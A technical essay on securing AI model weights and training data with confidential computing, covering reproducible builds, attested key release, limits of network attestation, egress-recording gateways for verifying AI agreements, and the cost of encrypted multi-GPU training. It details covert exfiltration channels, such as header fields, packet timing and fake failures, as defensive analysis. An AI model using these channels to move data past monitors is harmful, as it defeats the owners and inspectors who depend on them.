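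Training code is harder to review than serving code because researchers change it often and it has more legitimate outputs. A serving program has to send out answers, but the training program in the rented cluster writes 6 TB checkpoints, and 20 GB of training data would be easy to hide in one. The dataset's owner has to check what the program writes and who will hold the key to that output.

Reviewers read source code, but the machine runs a compiled program, and an attacker who controls the build server can add malicious code during the build. Even if no attacker controls the server, when the model owner builds the program, the data owner can't be sure that the model owner hasn't added a way to copy the data.

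A reproducible build lets reviewers check that a published program came from the code they reviewed. One party compiles the program and publishes the result, and the others compile the same source and compare. If every byte matches, the program came from that source, unless a shared compiler or other build tool was malicious. The packaging steps have to be reproducible too, because the measurement covers the whole image. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX evidence and got the same hash as the official version. It also found a build script that reuses an old build environment if one is present, which can change the result.

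Where an exact match isn't possible, specialists can use binary analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, but this takes more judgement. Either way, they also have to consider the outside software in the image, such as Python, PyTorch and the operating system's libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

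Some customers want to run a developer's model on their own machines, which makes them the infrastructure operator. NVIDIA has published a reference design in which the developer delivers the model encrypted and a service releases the key after attestation. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for the conditions for releasing the key.

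The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's developer signs it, and so does the custodian, who runs the key-release service. The manifest that the service accepts must be fixed before a request arrives. If the service accepted any manifest with valid signatures, an attacker could write one, sign it with their own keys and send it with the request.

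OPAQUE's public demonstration requests a key twice, once with an approved measurement and once with a changed one. In a run that the Agentic AI Foundation published, the service released a key for the approved measurement and refused the changed one because it wasn't on the accepted list. But the evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. The service and the protected workload also ran in the same ordinary Python process (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The specification's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. They are useful for finding errors in the release logic but don't test whether any hardware keeps the weights secret.

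OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. A developer would still need to test the exact machines it plans to use. The check also can't detect forged evidence if an attacker has extracted a genuine signing key from the hardware. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

The manifest can also require the workload to renew its permission at regular intervals. If a renewal fails, the workload must stop serving the model and erase its key. This lets the developer end a customer's access, but it depends on the approved program obeying the rule and on a clock that the customer can't turn back. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, who wrote the foundation's article, concedes that the Python code alone can't prove that a production machine has erased the key from memory.

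## What can attestation prove about the state of a network?

A key-release policy can require a virtual machine to boot an approved image, but the owner of the 1 TB of weights wants the broader assurance that the weights can't leave the rented cluster. A provider that promises "network isolation" may mean any of the five claims below, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What the customer still has to trust | How long it stays true |
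|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This machine has no network interface, or has these firewall rules | The measurement of an image that contains the rules | The TEE; the people who reviewed the image; any code that can change the rules | Until something inside the machine changes the rules |
| 2. This switch or network card booted this firmware | Measurements that the device signs | The manufacturer; the firmware itself | Until a restart, an update or a successful attack on the running firmware |
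| 3. The device is now running this configuration | A signed hash of the settings, if the device measures them | The software that reads the settings; whoever judged what they do | Until the next change, which may be seconds away |
| 4. No other path out exists | An inspection of the building, its cables and its equipment | The inspectors, guards and technicians | Until someone adds a cable, a radio or a drive |
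| 5. This traffic, and only this, left | Hashes recorded at every exit and checked against the declared traffic | That the recorder covers every exit; that the sample was large enough | Permanently for the recorded period, but not for any later traffic |

Attestation supports claims about a machine's own rules and a device's firmware fairly well. It supports claims about the device's current configuration only where the manufacturer chose to measure the settings. People have to establish that there is no other path out of the network. Unless they do, a record of outgoing traffic can't show that nothing else left.

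### Firewall rules inside the image

A model owner can put the egress rules in the virtual machine itself. The image might contain a file of rules that allow connections only to the verifier, the KMS and one storage account, and a start-up program that loads them before anything else runs. Measured boot hashes both, so if the provider edits either one, the hash changes and the KMS withholds the key.

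An image can also leave out networking altogether. The host decides which virtual devices to attach, so the evidence may not rule out a network card, but it can show that the kernel has no driver for one. Such a machine still has to receive its key and inputs and return results, normally over a local channel to the host. A program on the host can forward whatever comes out, so the model owner has to check what the approved program writes to that channel.

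The larger difficulty is that firewall rules can change after boot. If the image lets someone log in with administrator rights, that person can delete the rules with one command. The registers stay the same because the machine hasn't loaded and measured anything new. If the KMS requests evidence an hour later, the processor signs the same approved values. The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the measurements still date from start-up.

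The owner can make the network rules hard to change by leaving remote login out of the image, making the file system read-only and denying the model-serving program permission to change network settings. The image can also extend a register whenever the rules change, so that the next attestation fails. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can change the rules without extending the register.

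Some rules also depend on information from outside the image. If the file names a storage service by its domain name, the machine has to look up the address, and the provider may run the DNS server that answers. The provider could then redirect the connection to its own machine without breaking any rule, so the approved program has to check the TLS certificate of the machine it reaches. Rules downloaded at start-up are also outside the image, and the hash covers only the program that downloads them. The owner can solve this by signing the rules and having the program check the signature.

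### Firmware in switches and network cards

Rules in a virtual machine's image restrict only that machine's traffic. The operator's filters are in routers, switches and network cards, so a customer who relies on those filters needs evidence from these devices too.

Some network devices contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can only extend. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024, RFC 9683) describes how to use a TPM for attestation. The device goes through a measured boot, as a confidential virtual machine does, but also keeps a log of what it measured. Later, the TPM signs its registers together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier recomputes the registers from the log to check that nobody has altered the entries, then compares them with reference values,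 which usually come from the manufacturer.

A compromised router could try to pass off a healthy router's signed report as its own. To prevent this, the manufacturer gives each device an identity key and a separate attestation key, with the same serial number in both certificates. The verifier uses the identity key to confirm which device it has connected to, and accepts only a report signed by the attestation key whose certificate has that serial number.

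Fedorkow and colleagues want to assure an administrator that a device's software and configuration were "authentic and unmodified when the device started". Their procedure doesn't cover the device's location or connectivity, and they leave continuous checks of running memory to future work. They also warn that if someone steals a TPM and puts it into a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell the counterfeit from the original, so they want the device's owner to protect it physically. In a rented cluster, the owner is the provider, which the customer may want to check.

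Network cards and switch chips often use a different method, described in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), an industry standard. The host or a management controller agrees on algorithms with the device, fetches its certificates, sends it a random challenge and requests its measurements. Signing the measurements is optional in SPDM, so a verifier has to require a signature.

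NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, the BlueField-3 card and the NVLink6 switch chip, which connects GPUs. Customers depend on NVIDIA both to vouch for the devices and to supply the reference values.

These devices measure a fairly narrow set of properties. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* has 20 entries in use, including hashes of the firmware and its configuration, version numbers, hardware settings and device identifiers, but none covers forwarding tables or filter rules. None of the 11 entries in NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* covers them either. This gap is important because some operators run their egress filters on cards like BlueField-3, which have their own processors. A valid report from a BlueField-3 shows that its firmware is genuine, but not that the operator has loaded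 any filter rules.

A device can also report on its recent past. For each kind of debug token, which unlocks special functions, one ConnectX-9 entry reports whether a token is in use and whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. If a technician enabled debugging in the morning and disabled it before a noon check, the second value would still show that a token had been applied.

Devices that haven't been tampered with can also fail these checks. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* gives one set of reference values for a pair of NVSwitch chips, because both should run the same firmware except briefly during an update. A strict policy could therefore block the release of a key during a routine update.

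The device's evidence also has to reach whoever decides whether to release the key. The IETF's *EAT DA* (2026), a draft format, covers SPDM devices that a host assigns to a confidential virtual machine. A third-party verifier must authenticate each device before the virtual machine accepts it as trusted. This check could tie a particular network card to the virtual machine that uses it, but a switch further along the network would still need its own attestation.

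### Settings that change while the device runs

Firewall rules change much more often than firmware. RFC 9683 lets manufacturers measure security settings as well as code. By convention, measurements of code go into even-numbered registers and measurements of its settings into odd-numbered ones. A verifier needs every log entry for a register to check any of them, so the RFC suggests recording rare, important events such as configuration changes in separate registers from routine measurements. But the manufacturer decides what goes into each register, and a device that measures its settings only at start-up provides no evidence of later changes.

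Suppose an administrator at the provider opens a firewall rule at 02:00, copies the 1 TB of weights out at 1 Gbit/s, which takes 2.2 hours, and restores the rule at 04:15. The verifier checks at midnight and again at 06:00. If the device reports only its current settings, both checks look normal. If it extends a register at every change, the 06:00 check reveals both changes, but only after the copy is complete. Nobody can undo an extension without restarting the device, and the 06:00 check would also reveal a restart, because a TPM 2.0 report includes a count of resets.

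Birkholz, Voit and Pan (2026) call such delays potentially "unacceptably long" in *Attestation Event Stream Subscription*. In their draft, the verifier subscribes once and the device sends new evidence whenever its measured state changes, for example after an update or when someone plugs in a new module. Birkholz and colleagues had submitted the draft for publication by April 2026. SPDM 1.4 also has a notification mechanism, but NVIDIA's documentation describes version 1.1.

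Faster reports help more with weights than with data. An alarm within a minute leaves the operator over two hours to stop the transfer of 1 TB of weights at this speed, but less than two minutes to stop the transfer of the 20 GB dataset, which takes only 2.7 minutes. However, a device sends new evidence only for changes it measures.

Even a current, correctly signed configuration doesn't prove what the network will do with a packet, because that also depends on routes the device has learned from its neighbours. An IETF wiki page about route attestation records the objection that deriving specific behaviour from a configuration is difficult or impossible. It also records the reply that simplified routing platforms and central orchestration can solve the problem, and that some operators have already done so. Both positions seem reasonable, but for different networks. A specialist can work out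 what a firewall with a dozen fixed rules and no dynamic routing will do, but a large cloud provider's network changes constantly and is much harder to analyse.

### Attesting a route

A customer who can check individual routers may also want to check the whole route. *NASR* (Cam-Winget and Iannone, 2025) proposed that the IETF work on proving that traffic has passed through devices, links and services that meet a customer's security requirements. The proposal combines device attestation with "proof of transit", in which routers on the agreed route leave cryptographic proof that a packet passed through them.

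A March 2025 IETF meeting discussed the example of banking traffic between the Swiss cities of Sion and Geneva. The shortest route runs through France, which breaks Swiss banking rules, so the bank wants proof that its traffic took the longer route through Switzerland. Proof of transit can show that a packet visited the Swiss routers, but not that none of them also sent a copy to France. The minutes record this limit: "Cannot prove that it does not go through other nodes" (IETF, 2025).

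Someone at the meeting also asked about lawful interception and was told that attestation can confirm that a router does what it is supposed to do, including interception if that is one of its intended functions. So a router can pass every check while its approved software copies traffic.

Of the participants, 47 said the problem was tractable, 52 said it was not and 10 gave no opinion. They rejected the proposed charter for a working group by 57 to 34, with 14 giving no opinion. The responsible IETF official suggested first doing as much as possible in the existing attestation group. The IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)* page lists the effort's exploratory meeting as concluded in May 2025.

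*Trusted Path Routing* (Birkholz, Voit and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower scheme that avoids some of these difficulties by controlling which routers may carry sensitive traffic. Each router obtains a signed verdict from a verifier. When the router connects to a neighbour, it presents this verdict with a new TPM report that includes the neighbour's nonce. The neighbour adds the link to a "trusted topology" only if both pass, and the network sends sensitive traffic only over such links. The routers repeat the check periodically, so a router that later fails drops out of the topology.

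This would help in a large network by keeping traffic away from routers with known flaws or altered software. But the verifier only has to assess the hardware, the device's identity and its programs, while assessing its configuration is optional. The trusted topology may also include unattested devices, as long as they cannot read the packets, so the scheme still relies on encryption for part of the route. The July 2025 draft was set to expire in January 2026.

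### Why no chip can sign that there is no other way out

A device can sign statements only about what it can observe. A 64-port switch could sign a list of the devices connected to its ports. It can't observe a second network card that connects one of those servers to a different switch, the separate cable to the server's management controller, or a technician who leaves with a drive. Attesting the other switch adds its ports to the list, but further reports can't prove that the list is complete, because a device that nobody knows about doesn't send one.

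Some equipment can't produce an attestation because it has no processor. A passive optical splitter, for example, is a piece of glass that diverts part of the light in a fibre to a second fibre. The receiving switch might detect that the signal is weaker, but a dirty connector also weakens it.

The claim that no other path exists is therefore a claim about everything in the building. To support it, people have to trace the cables, open the racks, look for radios and search anyone who leaves. Their findings can no longer be relied on once someone could have changed something unobserved, so the operator also needs locks, seals, cameras and guards.

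If the weights are readable only inside TEEs and the approved code encrypts everything it sends, someone who adds a cable gets only ciphertext. This is a good reason to spend effort on the image first, since a customer can check an image remotely. Network isolation is still needed in case the TEE is compromised or the code leaks, which is when an extra path is most useful to a thief. It is also needed for data that people have to read outside a TEE, such as training examples on an annotator's workstation.

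A cloud provider can give customers a list of the firewall rules around their machines, and could sign that list. The signature would show only that the provider issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. The provider controls both the software that reads the rules and the key that signs them, so a dishonest provider, or an intruder who had taken over its management system, could sign a false list. In TEE attestation, by contrast, the manufacturer puts the signing key where the provider is not supposed to be able to reach it.

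The provider's testimony still has some value because a customer can hold the provider to it in court and compare it with the results of audits and isolation tests. The provider could strengthen it by running the filter inside a TEE that measures the filter's rules. The customer would then have hardware-backed evidence that a filter with these rules exists, but would still need to know that all the traffic passes through it.

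### When the operator copies the traffic, and when the code leaks

Suppose the virtual machine in the rented cluster has passed attestation, and its rules allow connections only to the verifier, the KMS and one storage account. The provider then configures the switch to copy every packet to a recorder, which is a standard troubleshooting function. The virtual machine's evidence stays the same because its image and rules haven't changed. The provider now has all the traffic but can't read it, because the virtual machine encrypts its files before uploading them and its connection to the KMS ends inside the TEE.

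The provider can still learn about the workload from the pattern of encrypted traffic. A 1 TB download at start-up suggests a model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A 6 TB upload every half hour reveals the checkpoint schedule, and when the uploads stop, the run has probably finished or failed. If the machine later serves customers and sends each token in its own message, the length of each encrypted message hints at the length of the token. The provider can also keep a recording of the traffic in case decryption becomes possible.

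This result depends on where the encryption ends. In the typical data centre that Cankaya and colleagues describe, a gateway at the entrance decrypts TLS traffic and passes it on to the servers. They note that unencrypted communication inside data centres is not unusual. Traffic copied behind such a gateway would contain readable prompts and answers, so the model owner has to insist that customers' connections end inside the TEE as well.

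Now suppose the provider is honest and copies nothing, but the virtual machine can connect to any address. The approved training program includes an error-reporting library. Whenever a batch of training examples causes an error, the library sends the batch to the library developer's server so engineers can reproduce the error. If errors are frequent, much of the 20 GB dataset could leave the virtual machine within days.

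All the evidence in this example is valid, but the library still sent the records to a stranger's server. The image matches its reference value, the GPU passes its checks, and the switches run genuine firmware. The provider may see connections to an unfamiliar address in its logs, but it can't read what was sent because the library used TLS. An allow-list would have blocked the uploads, and a reviewer who noticed the library could have removed it. More evidence about the switches' firmware would not have prevented the uploads. It also would not have stopped the provider from copying the traffic, because copying traffic is a normal function of that firmware.

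### Recording everything that leaves

To prove which traffic left a network, someone has to record all of it in a way that neither the operator nor the party checking it can falsify. Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" to do this for international AI agreements, under which a data centre operator would need to show an inspector that it hasn't secretly sent out the results of undeclared work. The operator would also want to keep its trade secrets from the inspector. A model owner who distrusts a provider has a similar problem.

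For outgoing traffic, the design works like this:

1. Every link between the cluster and the outside world passes through one of these devices. One possible position is just inside the gateway that handles TLS, where the traffic is readable.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely. For example, a computer that opens a connection typically picks a port number from a range of 28,232, so the choice can carry almost 15 hidden bits.
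3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. It hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
5. The operator keeps the original contents. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a separate facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same traffic.

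The new header values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who can guess a connection's sequence numbers may be able to hijack it. But if either party alone chose the values, it could use them to send hidden messages, so the device gets its random numbers from both. Each party first commits to a number without revealing it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can control the result. They prepare these values in bulk to avoid delaying packets, and use them in strict order.

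The operator and the inspector don't both have to trust any one processor in the device, because each can check the other's with optical splitters. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the light on the fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. The inspector can watch the cleaned traffic in the same way to check that the device used the agreed random values. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the observing party from interfering.

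As in the replay checks on a model's answers, a random sample of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of including a false one if 0.1% of all records are false. But a theft could involve a much smaller share. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster outputs up to 40 GB a second, or about 3,460 TB a day. If a thief sends out the 1 TB of weights in one day in place of ordinary answers, and all records are the same size, 0.03% of that day's records are false and 3,200 checks have a 60% chance of finding one. If the thief sends out the 20 GB dataset instead, only 0.0006% are false and the chance falls below 2%. The inspector would then need about 556,000 checks to have a 96% chance.

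The largest remaining hidden channel is in the model's answers, which is the source of the 40 Mbit/s estimate. A much smaller one uses fake hardware failures, in which the operator cuts an answer off at a chosen point. Each failure conveys up to 13 bits if the answer could have been 8,000 tokens long. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs should have about 96 real failures a day, so the operator could leak about 1 kbit a day without raising the failure rate. That is far too slow to copy weights, but it is enough to leak a 256-bit key in about five hours. Cankaya and colleagues suggest having the device add fake failures to mask the signal. They don't limit hidden messages that travel into the data centre.

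The hashes could also reveal the tokens they cover. If each hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary and find the match. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting about ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

Storage is affordable. In the worst case, the operator of the 100,000-GPU cluster would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Deciding who keeps the data is harder when the cluster is rented. If customers' connections end inside a TEE, the device can hash only ciphertext and the customer has the keys, so the provider would need the customer's help to answer an inspector's challenge.

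The record is complete only if the device covers every exit. The device can't establish this itself, so people have to, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it to physical monitoring. They mention hidden cables, radio emissions, signals over power lines and even heat as other possible paths.

Nobody has yet tested the device at scale. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 Mbit/s, and a single 100 Gbit/s link is about 2,500 times as fast. They note that other engineers have built packet scrubbers for 100 Gbit/s links and that the German stock exchange uses dozens of comparable network taps. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It will probably be harder to combine the parts in a device that withstands a hostile operator than to build any one of them.

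### Mapping the links between chips

A recorder at a cluster's exits doesn't capture traffic on the links inside it. Those links matter for verifying what the cluster can be used for, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, while much smaller groups of chips can run a model that answers customers' questions.

A verifier could check the links between chips by building a map from signed reports. SPDM lets two devices authenticate each other, so each chip could identify the device at the other end of each of its links and sign the result. The verifier would combine these reports and investigate any link that only one end had reported. A chip could still use unlisted links unless its firmware refused them, and attestation can show whether the chip is running approved firmware that does so. The map would still miss chips that don't take part and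 any relay that copies data from a listed link.

Another way is to limit the links with separate network equipment outside the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to verify international agreements about AI development* (2024), which explores how such equipment could cap bandwidth so that a cluster can run some workloads and not others. Cankaya and colleagues also build on proposals for network taps and for a "digital perimeter" that commits an operator to a record of its cluster's traffic, and they are working on taps for the internal links.

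A bandwidth cap could prevent ordinary training across the two halves of a cluster while still letting them exchange a model's answers. If an inspector limited the link between the halves to 1 Gbit/s, exchanging a full set of gradients for the 500-billion-parameter model, which is 1 TB, would take 2.2 hours. Ordinary training needs an exchange every few seconds. The same link could carry 59 million tokens of answers a second at 17 bits each.

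A thief could move the finished weights over the same link in 2.2 hours and the 20 GB dataset in 2.7 minutes. A bandwidth cap can therefore enforce a treaty on training and still be far too high to protect the files.

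## Can a whole training run be encrypted and attested?

A developer can now encrypt and attest training on one server with eight GPUs, and NVIDIA offers a rack that extends the protection to 72 GPUs. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs. Most of the technology needed to protect such a run exists, but protected traffic between servers is slow, and the most detailed measurements so far cover a single server.

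The 500-billion-parameter model in the running example is too big to train on one server. Its weights, gradients and optimizer state take up about 8 TB. An NVIDIA B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 44 GPUs, or six eight-GPU servers, before counting intermediate results.

### The path of the data through one step

Suppose the developer spreads each copy of the model over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and several such groups train on different examples at the same time. One training step then works like this:

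1. A confidential virtual machine on each server fetches encrypted pieces of the dataset and decrypts them with a key it received after attestation.
2. It sends a batch of examples to its GPUs.
3. The GPUs compute the gradients, constantly exchanging intermediate results with each other.
4. The groups add up their gradients over the network, so that every copy of the model makes the same change.
5. The GPUs update the weights. Every half hour, the program also encrypts a checkpoint and writes it to storage.

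| Stretch | Form of the data | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to virtual machine | Ciphertext | Encryption before upload |
| Virtual machine's memory | Plaintext only to software inside | The CPU's TEE |
| CPU to GPU | Ciphertext | AES-GCM |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | The GPU blocks outside access |
| GPU to GPU in one server | Ciphertext on newer GPUs | NVLink encryption |
| Server to server | Plaintext unless someone adds encryption | Software in the virtual machine, or the network card |
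| Virtual machine to checkpoint storage | Ciphertext | Encryption before writing |

The dataset is the easiest part to protect because little of it moves in each step. A step that uses four million tokens, at four bytes each, needs 16 MB of data for the entire group, while the gradients for the same step take up 1 TB.

### Between CPU and GPU

A GPU normally reads its input directly from the computer's memory, but a TEE blocks that access. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual workaround. The GPU's driver encrypts each batch with the key it negotiated at start-up and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it internally. Each side counts the messages, so decryption fails if an attacker resends an old one.

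This is much slower than direct access. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports about 10 GB/s per GPU in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. Adding processor threads didn't help, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single CPU core.

The delay hardly matters for the dataset. At 10 GB/s per GPU, the 64 GPUs would take about nine seconds to transfer a 6 TB checkpoint. Even if training stopped during each transfer, saving a checkpoint every half hour would take up only 0.5% of the time.

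A newer method removes the bounce buffer by using two standards, TDISP and IDE, to let the GPU join the TEE and read its memory directly over an encrypted link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their system.

### Between GPUs

Sources disagree about whether GPU TEEs work with more than one GPU. NVIDIA's documents had already reported that they do when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey published in April, reported that they don't. The survey took its claim from an earlier paper on AI chips and didn't test it.

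| NVIDIA generation | Largest protected group | Links between its GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

On Hopper, one virtual machine must take all eight GPUs in the server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA extended attestation to those switches but left NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. Someone with physical access could therefore tap it. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms this but points out that an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can decode a proprietary link. That difficulty might deter a dishonest technician, but it probably wouldn't deter a state.

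Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, but the feature arrived later than the chip. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user whose eight-GPU virtual machine showed no NVLink connection learned that support would come in a later release. Later posts in the thread confirm working systems with driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid then ran both training and model serving on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink, which shows that it works within a single server.

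The evidence about the rack comes mainly from its manufacturer. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain that includes the processors and the connections between them. Even if each of its 72 GPUs had no more memory than a B200, the rack would have 13 TB of GPU memory, enough for one copy of the example model in training. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the cloud provider CoreWeave has offered the rack since October. Renting the hardware doesn't guarantee that confidential mode is on for the whole rack, so a customer should ask the provider whether it is.

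Ansari's broader point still holds. The largest runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators, so they extend far beyond one protected server or rack.

### Between servers

Training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it. Gradients instead travel from the GPU to the virtual machine's memory, across the network to another virtual machine, and into that machine's GPU. They cross the slow CPU–GPU link at both ends.

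In the example, each of the 64 GPUs holds 15.6 GB of gradients. The usual method for adding up gradients across many groups requires each GPU to send nearly twice its share, or about 31 GB. This takes 0.6 seconds with direct access to a 400 Gbit/s network card, and 3.1 seconds at 10 GB/s through the bounce buffer. If a step normally takes ten seconds and the GPUs can't compute during the transfer, the extra 2.5 seconds means that protection adds roughly 25% to the training time from this exchange alone. Good training software would hide part of the delay by sending some gradients while the GPUs are still computing others. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

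The data also needs encryption while it crosses the network. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 Gbit/s. But if the network card does the encrypting and isn't part of the TEE, a hostile host could read the gradients before they reach the card. A developer that distrusts the provider should therefore have software in the virtual machine encrypt the gradients before they leave it. This second encryption probably isn't the bottleneck, since Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can encrypt 13.9 GB/s, more than the link from a GPU delivers.

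TDISP could eventually solve both problems. If the GPU and the network card both supported it, they could exchange data directly inside the protected area.

### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same machine, once with confidential mode and once without. For training on eight GPUs, they measured these times per step:

| Model | Unprotected | Protected | Extra time |
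|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A 13% increase in training time would extend a 90-day run to 102 days.

The GPUs calculate just as fast in confidential mode and use no more power. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. In separate tests, encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10% to 18% and increased the time for small transfers from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The lost bandwidth can't fully explain the 24% slowdown in the second row, because an 18% loss would make even a step that consisted entirely of NVLink transfers take only 22% longer. The delay on small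 transfers probably contributes.

They give a different explanation for why protection slows 8-bit training so much, which is that faster arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up more of it. But in their test the 8-bit step was longer than the 16-bit step even without protection. Their setup may not have suited 8-bit training, so other developers shouldn't assume they will lose 24%. Their advice to use 16-bit numbers for protected training is reasonable until someone tests a better-tuned setup.

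Encryption slows the serving of a finished model less than it slows training, if the serving software handles it well. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four for a large model that wrote long answers. With standard serving software on one GPU, the loss was 34% to 39%. One cause was the fixed delay for each command the CPU sends to the GPU, which rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The larger cause was that the software had to wait for each new token to pass through the bounce buffer before starting the next step. Moving that copy to a separate thread and bundling the commands reduced the loss to under 1%.

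This probably explains why *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger slowdowns. An 8-billion-parameter model on a single H200 lost 62.8% of its throughput when it handled one request at a time, and 35% with 64 requests. A fixed delay per step would produce this pattern, because a larger batch spreads it over more tokens. NVLink can't have been the cause, because only one GPU was in use.

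NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance. That is realistic for well-configured serving, but a developer planning a training run should allow for a performance loss of over 10% on one server and measure the loss across multiple servers before committing to a schedule.

Confidential mode also makes slow code harder to diagnose, because it disables the GPU performance counters that engineers use to find bottlenecks. It disables them because they could reveal what a workload is doing. NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps the encryption but makes the counters available. The model owner's release policy should reject that mode for the real weights.

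### Attesting thousands of machines

A training run on 16,000 GPUs uses 2,000 eight-GPU servers. Each server needs keys and must verify that the servers it exchanges gradients with are genuine, because a fake server that joined the run would receive parts of the model in plaintext.

It is simpler for each server to attest once to a central service than for every pair of servers to check each other's evidence. With 2,000 servers, this takes 2,000 checks instead of two million. The service gives each server a short-lived certificate for the run, which the servers use to set up encrypted connections with each other. But whoever controls the service can admit a false server, so the model owner has to protect it as carefully as the KMS.

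Attestation has to continue throughout the run because machines fail. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume for large clusters, 16,000 GPUs would have nearly eight failures a day, or about 700 in 90 days. A GPU loses its memory keys when it resets, so a restarted server must attest again before it can load the last checkpoint. If a person had to approve every key release, the whole run could stop several times a day to wait for approval. Key release therefore has to be automatic, and the key service has to stay online.

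A replacement server is harder to verify than a restarted one, because its chips have different identity keys. If the model owner accepts any genuine machine of the right type, that includes one in an attacker's laboratory, where the attacker has unlimited time to work on it. Accepting only listed chips avoids this, but someone has to update the list after every replacement. The provider's technicians know which chips they installed, but an owner that doesn't trust the provider needs its own inventory or an independent witness. Under either policy, the owner should revoke the old server's certificate, or a technician could repair the server and reconnect it elsewhere.

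Firmware updates can stop a run unexpectedly. Suppose the manufacturer announces a security flaw on day 30, and the owner's policy requires up-to-date firmware. The running servers keep their keys, but if one fails on day 31, the KMS won't release a key to it while it has the old firmware, and the run can't continue without a replacement.

The owner could save a checkpoint, stop the run, update every server and attest them all again. This fixes the flaw fastest, but it leaves the entire cluster idle during the update, and the new firmware might cause new problems. Updating the servers in small groups avoids a long stop but works only if old and new versions can train together, and the policy has to accept both until the last server is done. Or the owner could allow the old firmware for a fixed period. That may be sensible for a flaw that requires physical access to a well-guarded building,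 but not for one that a cloud administrator can exploit remotely. The owner should choose between these options before the run starts, when no one is under pressure to get an expensive cluster working again.

Cluster managers such as Kubernetes must also be restricted. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine, which defeats the purpose of shutting out the host. In their system, a measured part of the operating system also hashes the training or serving program, and a separate service releases keys only to that program. They also disable the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. This extra layer had no measurable effect on speed in their serving tests.

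NVIDIA also offers Confidential Bare Metal, in which the model's owner controls and verifies a dedicated server while the provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This shuts out the provider's administrators but not the developer's.

Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 operators to verify attestation continuously and log the results in a way that reveals tampering. For a long run, such a log would let the model owner check afterwards which servers had access to the weights, when they joined and which firmware they used.

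### Data from several owners

Owners who don't want to send their data to a shared cluster can use federated learning. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own premises and sends only its changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. However, the model then runs on machines that belong to other organisations.

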